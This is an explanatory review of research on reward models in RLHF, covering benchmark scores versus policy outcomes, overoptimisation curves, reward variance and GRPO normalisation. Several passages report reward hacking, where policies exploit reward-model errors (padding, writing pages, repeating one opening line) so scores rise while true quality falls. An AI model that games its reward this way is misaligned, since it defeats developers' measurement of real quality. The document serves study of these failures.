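| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 60.6 | 51.5 | 61.8 |

All four reward models improved the policy by about 5 or 6 points. The one with the highest RewardBench score led to the lowest average, although only 1.2 points separate the best from the worst. The larger UltraFeedback model, which did best in best-of-N sampling, also led to the highest average after PPO. Its advantage was mainly in school mathematics (GSM8K).

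Ivison and colleagues also saw signs of the prompt mismatch. To improve performance in mathematics, they tried PPO with mathematical prompts instead of general ones. The 13-billion-parameter UltraFeedback reward model gave worse results with any prompts other than UltraFeedback's own. With both 70-billion-parameter reward models, prompts from GSM8K's training set led to large gains, and the best policy rose from 46% to 62% on GSM8K. A larger reward model may therefore work better with unfamiliar prompts, though even the 70-billion-parameter UltraFeedback model did poorly with mathematical prompts from other sources.

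In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) made the stronger claim that moderately accurate reward models produce better policies than the most accurate ones. They trained three sizes of T5, an older language model, to write long answers to factual questions, using reward models that judged relevance, factuality or completeness. They stopped the reward models' training at different points to get a range of accuracies, such as 64% to 77% for factuality. In all three tasks, the most accurate reward model did not produce the best policy.

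This is weak evidence that a reward model's accuracy itself harms the policy. The finished policies were scored by three further reward models with accuracies of 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%. These are about as accurate as the best reward models under test, so their scores were too unreliable to distinguish policies that differed only slightly. Chen and colleagues also searched many combinations of reward model and training length for the best result. If the combinations differ mainly by chance, the best result will usually come from a reward model other than the most accurate one. They acknowledge that they used one dataset, one family of policies and one reward-model architecture.

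The idea that a reward model has to suit its policy also dates from 2024, when *It Takes Two* reported discrepancies between policies and reward models and proposed SEAM, an automated measure of how well the two fit together.

### Tests from 2026

No published experiment seems to have repeated the lineage comparison with other policies. The closest is *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), in which Shang, Strauss and colleagues trained four small policies from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families, with 1 to 3 billion parameters. They trained each policy three times with each of 13 reward models, chosen to cover a wide range of RewardBench 2 scores, for a total of 156 runs. They used RLOO, an algorithm closely related to GRPO, and saw similar results with GRPO itself.

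A separate reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the golden reward, which was used both to decide which response in each pair was better and to measure how much the policy had improved. The main comparison measured accuracy on the prompts used in training. These conditions favour accuracy as a predictor because the prompts are familiar and both measurements use the same standard. Even so, the Spearman correlation between accuracy and the policy's improvement stayed below 0.4 for every policy and was negative in some settings. Results were similar for accuracy on RewardBench 2 and when a GPT model judged the policies' answers.

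Shang and colleagues conclude that a reward model's usefulness depends on the policy it trains. That fits the lineage effect, but they didn't design the experiment to isolate lineage, and larger policies may behave differently.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for judging answers by individual users' preferences, has similarly modest results. Its Spearman correlation was 0.37 with PPO results, compared with 0.14 and 0.03 for two rival benchmarks, and 0.26 with best-of-N sampling results. These values are all multiples of 1/35, as they would be if each correlation came from ranking six reward models. With so few models, a correlation of 0.37 could easily be chance.

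### Copy the recipe instead of the checkpoint

Malik and colleagues conclude that a good benchmark score is necessary but not sufficient for successful RLHF. For best-of-N sampling, they think developers can use the benchmark to pick a finished reward model. For PPO and similar algorithms, they advise developers to "take the recipe" of a high-scoring reward model, using the same preference data and training settings but starting from a model in the policy's own lineage.

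The combined Tulu and Skywork data produced the highest benchmark scores for every starting model tested. Reward models trained on this data from Llama Instruct led to policies that scored 54.5 and 55.8 after PPO, while one trained from Tulu 3 8B SFT led to a policy that scored 60.4.

But most of that gain comes from matching the lineage. Reward models trained on the Tulu data alone scored about 8 points lower on the benchmark and led to policies at 59.5 and 60.3. The benchmark can also rank the worse recipe higher. For every starting model with results for both datasets, the best reward model trained on Skywork data alone outscored the best one trained on Tulu data alone, but the Skywork-only reward models did worse in PPO. A developer who copies a recipe therefore also needs to check that its preference data covers the prompts they plan to train on.

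The advice also depends on other developers publishing their training recipes. For example, outsiders couldn't rebuild the Skywork model that set a record on RM-Bench from a different starting point, because Skywork hasn't released its preference data.

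## How does optimising against an imperfect reward model go wrong?

A response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. In a random sample of responses, overrating and underrating roughly cancel out. But training and best-of-N sampling both select for high scores, so they disproportionately favour responses that the reward model overrates.

Suppose the true quality of a policy's responses is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model's score adds an independent error with the same distribution. In best-of-16 sampling, the selected response then has an average score of 2.50 but an average quality of 1.25, so half of its score is error on average. With a perfect reward model, the average quality would be 1.77.

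In this example, more searching still improves quality, but by half as much as it raises the score. In real training, quality often rises and then falls while the score keeps rising, as in some of PPE's best-of-K curves. This overoptimisation is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target.

### A reward model in place of people

Measuring overoptimisation takes quality ratings for thousands of responses at many stages of training, and human ratings on that scale would cost too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human raters with a large reward model and defined its scores as the true quality of the responses.

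1. **Label.** A policy wrote pairs of responses, and InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which supplied the golden reward, marked the one it scored higher as chosen. This produced 100,000 preference pairs.
2. **Train proxies.** The team trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the pairs. These proxies stand in for a reward model trained on human labels.
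3. **Optimise.** They used each proxy for best-of-N sampling and for PPO, usually with a policy of 1.2 billion parameters, and tracked the golden reward.

One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows the answers a 12-million-parameter proxy picked as N grew.

| N | Answer picked | Proxy's score | Golden reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
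| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy ranked the right answer first among ten responses, but not among thirty. Results for single prompts are erratic, as the last row shows, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves.

### The two curves

Gao and colleagues fitted one curve for each method:

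$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

*R* is the gain in average golden reward over the starting policy. The distance *d* is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. The coefficient α reflects how much golden reward the policy gains as it moves away, and β reflects how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that gain. Each method and each proxy has its own values of α and β.

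For best-of-N sampling, the KL divergence has a standard formula:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

The formula for the divergence between best-of-N sampling and the original policy, ln N − (N−1)/N, follows from the ranking of responses alone. If a response outscores a fraction *u* of the policy's responses, best-of-N sampling makes it *N u*^(N−1) times as likely to be the output, and averaging the logarithm of that ratio over the outputs gives the formula. The divergence is 1.84 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural) for N = 16 and 2.50 nats for N = 32. The formula can overstate the divergence when the policy has few distinct responses. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives an example in which the true value never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large N is.

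The best-of-N curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at *d* = 2 (a KL divergence of 4 nats) and the gain is 1.00.

| N | KL divergence | *d* | Gain in golden reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 32 | 2.50 | 1.58 | 0.96 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

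The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1). In both formulas, a larger β lowers the peak and moves it closer to the starting policy, so a bad reward model can limit a policy even if the developers stop optimising at the peak.

The team chose the best-of-N form using data up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000 well. Larger proxies had smaller values of β and so allowed higher peaks. More preference data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely beat chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller one but peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

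PPO moved much further from the starting policy, as measured by KL divergence, than best-of-N sampling did to reach the same golden reward, so Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare methods. This casts doubt on the claim by PPE's developers that choosing the best of 32 answers moves a policy about as far as PPO does. It may also explain why good results in best-of-16 sampling didn't carry over to PPO in the RewardBench 2 experiments. Best-of-16 sampling stays close to the starting policy, where a reward model's errors have had little chance to accumulate.

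### Why the golden reward falls

Gao and colleagues discuss four kinds of Goodhart effect, using an existing classification:

- **Regressional:** the score contains random error, and selection favours responses with lucky errors, as in the best-of-16 example above.
- **Extremal:** a pattern that held in the training data breaks down outside it. Longer answers may be better up to a few paragraphs, but a policy can learn to write pages.
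- **Causal:** a feature accompanies quality without producing it. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative.
- **Adversarial:** the policy deliberately manipulates the reward model. The team thought their models were too weak to do this.

If the quality and the error are independent and normally distributed, the regressional effect alone can't make the golden reward fall, only make the gains smaller than the scores suggest. The team therefore attributes most of the fall to the extremal effect. A benchmark can measure random error on its stored responses, but it can't show how the reward model will behave on kinds of response missing from the benchmark.

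### Ten reward models with flipped labels

Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxy reward models with equal loss on held-out pairs withstand optimisation equally well. If that held generally, a benchmark could replace many training runs. Wen, Lou and colleagues tested a similar idea, using accuracy instead of loss, in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024, published at ICLR 2025).

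The experiment used ten reward models, all trained from Llama 3 8B Instruct on the same roughly 105,000 preference pairs, but with the chosen and rejected labels swapped in a different share of the pairs for each model. Each reward model in turn supplied the golden reward, with the other nine as proxies. This gave 90 combinations from ten PPO runs, because every reward model could score every policy. The combinations aren't independent, so they carry less information than 90 separate experiments would.

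The team measured the outcome with the normalised drop ratio (NDR):

$$\mathrm{NDR} = \frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}$$

*J* is a policy's average golden reward. The starting policy is π₀, π is the policy optimised with the proxy, and π* is the policy optimised with the golden reward under the same settings. If *J* starts at 1.0 and rises to 2.5 with the proxy and 3.0 with the golden reward, the ratio is 1.5/2.0, or 0.75. A ratio of 1 means that the proxy raised *J* as much as the golden reward did, and a negative ratio means that optimising with the proxy lowered *J*. Despite the name, a higher ratio is better.

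The starting policy was also Llama 3 8B Instruct, and the prompts were 2,733 distinct ones from RewardBench. For best-of-N sampling the team used N = 1,280, which required 35 million responses. These are the correlations between accuracy on RewardBench's pairs and the ratio:

| | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Mean reciprocal rank of the most accurate proxy's policy | 0.63 | 0.52 |

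The last row shows how well a developer does by picking the most accurate proxy. The reciprocal rank is 1 if that proxy produces the best policy, 1/2 if it produces the second best, and so on. Picking at random from nine proxies would average 0.31, so accuracy helps, but in PPO the average is close to 1/2, the score for picking the second-best proxy every time. Proxies of similar accuracy also led to quite different results.

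These correlations depend on how the team made the proxies. Deliberately flipping labels makes prediction easier, as the weakened reward models did in the RewardBench 2 experiments. In two further best-of-N tests, the proxies differed in either base model or amount of training data. Accuracy was a much weaker predictor of results when only the amount of data differed, perhaps because those proxies were so similar.

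### Which test items predict the result?

Wen and colleagues next ranked many responses to each prompt by golden reward and built benchmark test sets from different parts of the ranking. For best-of-N sampling, the most predictive pairs had a chosen response from the middle of the ranking and a rejected one from lower down. For PPO, the chosen response had to come from near the top and the rejected one from the middle. They attribute the difference to PPO moving the policy further towards high-quality responses, so that more of the reward model's comparisons during training are between good responses.

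*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical reason to care about errors at the top of the ranking. The ideal solution to the RLHF objective multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/β), where *r* is the response's score and β here is the weight of the KL penalty, so errors at high scores count exponentially more. We can use this formula to compare two invented reward models on responses whose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1. One model ranks the worse half of the responses in reverse order, and the other reverses the better half. Each gets a quarter of all pairs wrong, so both have an accuracy of 75%.

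| KL divergence (nats) | Quality with errors in the worse half | Quality with errors in the better half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 1.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.50 |

These reward models would have the same ordinary accuracy score, yet optimising against one leads to the best possible responses, while optimising against the other eventually wipes out all the policy's gains.

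The source of the test responses mattered less than their rank. When Wen and colleagues drew all the test responses from the policy they were optimising, the Spearman correlation rose slightly for PPO, from 0.61 to 0.65, but fell for best-of-N sampling, from 0.75 to 0.64.

Changing the benchmark's prompts weakened its correlation with PPO results more than with best-of-N results. The team had GPT-4o reword some of the prompts or replace them with new ones of the same type, while the policies' test prompts stayed the same. The correlation with PPO results fell steadily as the share of changed prompts grew, while the correlation with best-of-N results held up better under rewording. Accuracy on one type of prompt also did not reliably predict PPO results on that type. For mathematics, the correlation was 0.61 with best-of-N sampling and 0.15 with PPO. The team suggests that in PPO, training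 on one kind of prompt affects the policy's answers to others.

#### More responses per prompt

A benchmark's developers can also collect more than two responses to each prompt. With five responses, accuracy over all ten possible pairs had a Spearman correlation of 0.66 with best-of-N results and 0.67 with PPO results, compared with 0.64 for both with one pair per prompt. Other ways of comparing the rankings did about as well. For a fixed total number of responses, having more responses per prompt was generally better than having more prompts, though the advantage shrank as the test set grew.

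But ranking five responses can take seven comparisons, enough to label seven ordinary pairs. Wen and colleagues therefore also held the number of comparisons fixed and simulated annotators who sometimes make mistakes. Under these conditions, extra responses still helped best-of-N sampling, but the benefit faded quickly, and they gave no significant advantage for PPO. A team that plans to use PPO and has a limited annotation budget therefore has little reason to pay for full rankings.

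### From accuracy to overoptimisation

If a reward model's errors were purely random, accuracy would be enough to calculate how much of the reward is real. Wen and colleagues derive the relationship in three steps:

1. The score is the golden reward plus independent noise. Both follow normal distributions centred on zero, with standard deviations σ_r for the golden reward and σ for the noise.
2. The reward model misjudges a pair when the difference in noise outweighs the difference in golden reward and points the other way. The probability of this depends only on the ratio σ/σ_r.
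3. When optimisation raises the average score to some level, the average golden reward rises to a fixed share of it, σ_r²/(σ_r² + σ²).

They calculated the accuracy numerically, but their integral has a simple solution:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\frac{\sigma}{\sigma_r} \qquad\qquad \text{real share} = \cos^2\!\big(\pi\,(1 - \text{accuracy})\big)$$

Here π is the constant 3.14159..., not the policy. With equal standard deviations, accuracy is 75% and half of the score is real, as in the best-of-16 example.

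| Accuracy | Share of the score that is real |
|---|---|
| 60% | 10% |
| 70% | 35% |
| 80% | 65% |
| 90% | 90% |

Wen and colleagues call this share the "degree of overoptimization", although a higher value means less of it.

In best-of-N sampling, some of the trained reward models lay far from the line the theory predicted. When the reward model with no flipped labels supplied the golden reward, the golden reward hardly ever fell, as expected from random error. When the one trained with 15% of its labels flipped supplied it, the golden reward fell with nearly every proxy, including some about as accurate as those in the first case. Random error of this kind can't produce a fall, so other Goodhart effects must have caused it, and the proxies' accuracy didn't reveal them. This is why some researchers have since built metrics intended to detect overoptimisation directly.

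### How realistic are these experiments?

A synthetic golden reward comes from a model that has its own flaws. In the riddle above, Gao and colleagues' golden reward model scored the pothole answer higher than the sponge, so a proxy that copied it perfectly would also have scored the wrong answer higher. The experiment measures how far the proxy departs from its labels, but not how far those labels depart from what people want. Gao and colleagues describe this as its main limitation. They also note that reward models tend to resemble one another. A proxy that makes the same errors as its golden model will look more reliable when that model judges it than when a person does.

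Wen and colleagues' design makes this resemblance especially strong, because the golden model and its proxies share a base model and most of their labels. Randomly flipped labels are also a milder kind of error than human annotators' systematic mistakes, such as favouring long answers, which a policy can learn to exploit. The team also tested public reward models, comparing their RewardBench accuracy with the results of best-of-32 sampling, as judged by GPT-4o. Accuracy again generally predicted the results, but reward models with similar accuracy still produced different results.

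Their PPO runs also left out the usual KL penalty, which might make accuracy look like a worse guide than it is in practice. Wen and colleagues repeated the PPO experiment with several penalties:

| KL penalty | Spearman correlation | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.38 |

A moderate penalty seems to improve the overall ranking but make the most accurate proxy less likely to produce the best policy. The evidence is weak, because the same reward models with no penalty gave a Spearman correlation of 0.48 in this experiment and 0.61 in the main one, a difference nearly as large as the penalty's apparent effect. The lack of a penalty probably doesn't explain why accuracy predicts PPO results imperfectly, since the correlation stayed well below 1 at every setting. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty had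 the same effect on the golden reward as stopping training early, though they warn that this could depend on their training settings.

### Does overoptimisation persist in current training?

DPO is also prone to over-optimisation, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the golden reward. A 2026 survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, concludes that the pattern is consistent across alignment methods and model sizes.

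A common remedy for overoptimisation is to collect new preference pairs from the latest policy and retrain the reward model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of this with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter golden reward model in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In the first round, the golden reward collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergences, but some overoptimisation remained, and most methods gained little after the third round. The best approach was to train each new reward model on all the pairs collected so far and restart the policy from its fine-tuned version. Policies that continued from an overoptimised version often failed to recover.

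More comparison data improves results slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the golden-reward experiment with a 70-billion-parameter golden model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters. They found that the best achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of ln *M* or of the KL divergence, whichever is smaller, where *M* is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 doubles ln *M*, which raises the theoretical limit by about 40%. A curve based on ln *M* itself fitted almost as well, so the exact shape is uncertain. They tested best-of-N sampling and an idealised form of reinforcement learning but didn't train any policies.

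Rubrics are another possible remedy. Zhang and colleagues refined theirs by asking a language model what distinguished one excellent response from another. Using the refined rubrics as the reward in GRPO raised a policy's win rate on medical prompts from 22% to 34% and reduced overoptimisation in longer runs. But *CARE* (2026) argues that a rubric written before training can't stay accurate as the policy's best responses change, and proposes updating the rubrics during training.

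Generative reward models have this problem too. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used DPO on fresh pairs of responses to train story-writing policies, with language models as judges. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes supplied the golden ratings. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate than judges that answered directly, yet the direct judges led to higher peak ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons. Policies lost an average of 130 rating points between the peak and the end of training with the reasoning judges, and 60 with the direct ones. One reasoning judge produced a better policy when it was 79.2% accurate than after further training had raised its accuracy to 82.3%.

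With reasoning judges, the largest policy (8 billion parameters) also peaked much earlier than the smaller ones, a pattern Gao and colleagues didn't see in their experiment. More capable policies may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, but the study didn't test whether this was the cause.

The advantage of direct judges is less certain than the falls in rating. The two kinds of judge were trained by different methods, and the golden model was a direct judge, so its ratings may have been biased towards policies trained with direct judges. When Raychev and colleagues used another model to compare 80 pairs of stories, it picked the story from the direct-judge policy 42 times, which is no better than chance. In one setting, when a direct-judge policy reached its peak golden rating, 94% of its stories began with the same line.

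## Why can an accurate reward model still teach slowly?

Overoptimisation comes from a reward model's errors, but training can also be very slow with a reward model that ranks every response correctly. This happens when the responses a policy is likely to write all get nearly the same score, because changing which of them it favours barely raises its reward. Razin and colleagues proved several results about this problem in March 2025 and tested them on policies with 1 to 3 billion parameters. They argue that a reward model needs to be accurate and also to produce enough variation in these scores, which they call *reward variance*.

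### Order and distance

For a prompt *x*, let *r* be the reward model's score and *g* the golden reward. Accuracy is the probability that the two put a pair of responses in the same order:

$$\text{accuracy} = P_{(y,y')\sim D}\Big[\operatorname{sign}\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big) = \operatorname{sign}\big(g(x,y)-g(x,y')\big)\Big]$$

*D* is the source of the pairs, such as a benchmark. Reward variance measures how widely the scores spread over the policy's own responses:

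$$\text{reward variance} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-\bar r)^2\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

Here *r̄* is the average score of the policy's responses, and *y* and *y′* in the second form are two independent draws from the policy.

Accuracy depends only on the sign of each gap between scores. Variance depends only on the size of the gaps, so a reward model that ranked everything backwards could still have plenty of it. Variance also depends on the policy, because a large gap counts for little if the policy hardly ever writes one of the two responses. (It is not the same thing as the variance of the gradient estimate.)

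### A worked example

Suppose a policy has three possible responses to a prompt, and two reward models score them. All the numbers are invented.

| Response | Probability | True quality | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.600 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair | 0.399 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Excellent | 0.001 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Model A ranks all three pairs correctly. Model B puts the fair response above the excellent one, so its accuracy is 67%.

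A language model computes a raw number, called a logit, for each option and converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function. If each response has its own logit, the gradient of the average score with respect to that logit is

$$p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

where *p* is the response's probability and the bracket is its advantage. Training raises or lowers each logit in proportion to this product.

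| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.009 | 0.400 |
| Reward variance | 0.001 | 0.240 |
| Gradient for the poor response | −0.0054 | −0.2397 |
| Gradient for the fair response | +0.0044 | +0.2396 |
| Gradient for the excellent response | +0.0010 | +0.0001 |

With model A, the excellent response has an advantage of 0.99 but a probability of only 0.001, so the product of the two is very small. The other two responses are likely, but their scores are so close that their advantages are tiny. The whole gradient is 48 times smaller than with model B. After one update with a step size of 1, the policy's average quality rises from 0.2005 to 0.2017 with model A and to 0.260 with model B. The KL penalty doesn't affect this update, because its gradient is zero while the policy still matches the reference model.

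If we treat training as a continuous process, in which one unit of time equals one such step, quality takes about 4 units to rise by 0.2 with model B and about 210 with model A. Model A's policy eventually does better, settling on the excellent response after roughly 1,000 units, while model B's policy stays with the fair one. But RLHF usually runs for only a few passes over the prompts, partly to avoid overoptimisation, so training may stop before model A's policy gets that far.

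### The lower bound on training time

The argument starts from a result that Razin, Zhou and colleagues proved in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023). For any policy that uses softmax to choose tokens, the gradient for a prompt is at most a constant times the reward variance to the power 1/3, whether the average reward is high or low. The same bound holds for PPO at the start of each iteration, when its objective has the same gradient as the average reward.

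A small gradient at the start doesn't by itself guarantee slow training, because the gradient could grow quickly. In the 2025 paper, Razin and colleagues showed that when the variance is low, the higher derivatives are small too, so the landscape is flat around the starting point as well as at it. Their Theorem 1 follows. If *t* is the time the policy needs to raise its average reward by a given amount, then

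$$t \;\ge\; \frac{C}{(\text{average reward variance over the training prompts})^{1/3}}$$

The variance is measured over the scores that the reward model used in training gives to the starting policy's responses. The bound applies to the gain in any reward, including the golden reward, because a policy that barely moves can't improve much on any of them. *C* depends on the size of the gain, the weight of the KL penalty, the maximum response length and how sensitive the policy's logits are to its parameters.

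A thousandfold drop in variance raises the minimum time only tenfold. For tabular policies, which have a separate logit for every response, the proofs use a stronger bound with the square root of the variance. In the three-response example, that bound gives minimum times of 5.8 units for model A and 0.4 for model B, far below the actual times of 210 and 4. For real language models, *C* also shrinks with the square of the response length, so the theorem describes a tendency but can't be used to predict how long a run will take.

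### Why accuracy doesn't settle the matter

By Theorem 2, for any starting policy there is a perfectly accurate reward model that takes arbitrarily long to produce a given gain, and a very inaccurate one that produces it quickly. The accurate model in the proof ranks all responses correctly but scores them within a very narrow range. The inaccurate one gives a single good response a score of 1, scores all the others near 0 and ranks those others in reverse. With 100 possible responses, it would rank at most 2% of pairs correctly, yet training with it moves the policy directly towards the good response. The time this takes is roughly inversely proportional to that response's starting probability.

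The general version of the theorem covers almost any two levels of accuracy, so some reward models teach quickly and others slowly at nearly every level. The theorem therefore doesn't show that accurate reward models tend to teach slowly.

By Theorem 3, the best reward model can depend on the policy. The theorem uses two reward models, each of which gives a high score to a different good response and the same low score to everything else. A policy that sometimes writes the first model's high-scoring response but almost never the second's will learn quickly from the first model and hardly at all from the second. The reverse is true for another policy of equal average quality. Similarly, if the fair and excellent responses in the three-response example swap probabilities, model A's variance rises from 0.001 to 0.24 and model B's falls from 0.24 to 0.06.

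Low reward variance doesn't affect best-of-N sampling, which uses only the order of the scores. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this method. Low variance could therefore be one cause of the lineage effect in the RewardBench 2 experiments, and Malik and colleagues cite reward variance as a factor in RLHF.

All three theorems assume exact gradients, which would require scoring every possible response. Real training estimates the gradient from a few samples, so a response with a probability of 0.001 usually doesn't appear. Theorems 2 and 3 also assume tabular policies, in which learning about one response has no effect on similar ones. A language model generalises between responses, which could speed up learning or slow it down.

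### Six reward models and one policy

To test the theory on real language models, Razin and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, and then trained it with RLOO on 8,284 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. ArmoRM supplied the golden reward. They trained five reward models on pairs labelled by ArmoRM, varying how many prompts had responses from the policy itself instead of from UltraFeedback. For the sixth, they multiplied ArmoRM's own scores by 0.001 on half the prompts, which preserves the ranking of responses to each prompt but removes nearly all the variance on that half.

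| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| *ArmoRM (golden reward)* | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

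The shrunken ArmoRM raised the golden reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. Over the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward model even raised the golden reward faster than training on the golden reward itself. The advantage was larger in a version with Pythia-1B fine-tuned on UltraFeedback. It was temporary because gains from the learned reward models levelled off sooner, and overoptimisation could eventually reverse them. The accurate reward models also moved the policy less from its starting point for the same gain in golden reward.

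The golden reward had so little variance partly because of how the team scaled the scores. They divided each reward model's scores by their standard deviation over all prompts and responses, so the total variance was 1 for every model. A reward variance of 0.256 therefore means that only about a quarter of the variance in ArmoRM's scores was between responses to the same prompt. The rest was between prompts, and RLOO can't learn from that because it compares each response only with others to the same prompt.

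The next table shows Pearson correlations with the gains after one epoch, for this experiment and three variations. The last column uses the average of variance and accuracy.

| Policy | Variance and gain in training reward | Variance and gain in golden reward | Accuracy on own responses and gain in golden reward | Combined measure and gain in golden reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.98 | 0.83 | −0.28 | 0.94 |
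| Pythia-1B | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, different golden reward | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

Variance was a good predictor of how fast the policy raised the score it was training on. It was a much weaker predictor of real improvement, except in the main experiment, where the correlation was 0.83. That estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.98, because it rests on only six reward models. The five learned reward models in that experiment also rank in the same order by variance as by accuracy on the policy's own responses, so they can't show which property mattered. The evidence that separates the two comes from the artificially shrunken model and the golden reward.

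### Four public reward models and six policies

A second experiment tested whether the best reward model changes with the policy. It used four public reward models with RewardBench scores from 65.4 to 90.9 and measured the average gain in golden reward over three runs each.

| Policy | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RewardBench score* | 90.9 | 88.4 | 74.5 | 65.4 |
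| Pythia-1B | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

The winning reward model changed only among the 1-billion-parameter policies. For the three larger policies, the reward model with the highest RewardBench score came first each time, though its lead in the last row is within the variation between runs. A developer who followed the benchmark would have done reasonably well here.

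High variance isn't enough either. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for all six policies and produced the largest gain in its own score every time. But it was the least accurate on the policies' responses, and its golden-reward gains were usually among the smallest.

### What normalisation changes

Multiplying all of a reward model's scores by 10 multiplies their variance by 100 without adding any information. Variance is therefore comparable between reward models only when their scores are on a common scale, and the comparison depends on the scale chosen. Razin and colleagues repeated the Pythia-1B experiment with a scale that gave every reward model the same average variance within prompts. The original variances still correlated at 0.94 with gains in the training reward, but at only 0.28 with gains in the golden reward. Theorem 1 gives the same minimum time for all the reward models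 on this scale, so it can't fully explain the differences between them.

PPO implementations often rescale rewards or advantages across a whole batch, and the Adam optimiser rescales the batch's gradient. Both can compensate for a reward model whose scores are close together on every prompt. But as Razin, Zhou and colleagues point out, neither helps a single prompt with low reward variance, because the other prompts in the batch still dominate the update. The team therefore shrank ArmoRM's scores on only half the prompts, since normalisation would have restored the original scores exactly if they had shrunk them all.

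GRPO goes further when it divides by the standard deviation of each prompt's own group. In the three-response example, 99.2% of groups of eight responses don't include the excellent response. Model A's scores in those groups are all 0 or 0.02 and model B's are all 0 or 1, so the division gives both models identical advantages and removes model A's slow start. GRPO would also have undone most of the shrinking of ArmoRM's scores. The exception is a group whose scores are so close that the small constant in the denominator is larger than the standard deviation. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) includes this constant in its formula.

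For rewards of 0 or 1, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) quantifies the effect of dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. If the policy solves a prompt with probability *p*, the gradient is proportional to the reward variance, *p*(1 − *p*), without the division, and to the square root of that variance with the division. A prompt that the policy solves 1% of the time therefore has 20% of the gradient of one it solves half the time, compared with 4% without the division. The division makes the objective less flat, but the objective still flattens out for very hard prompts.

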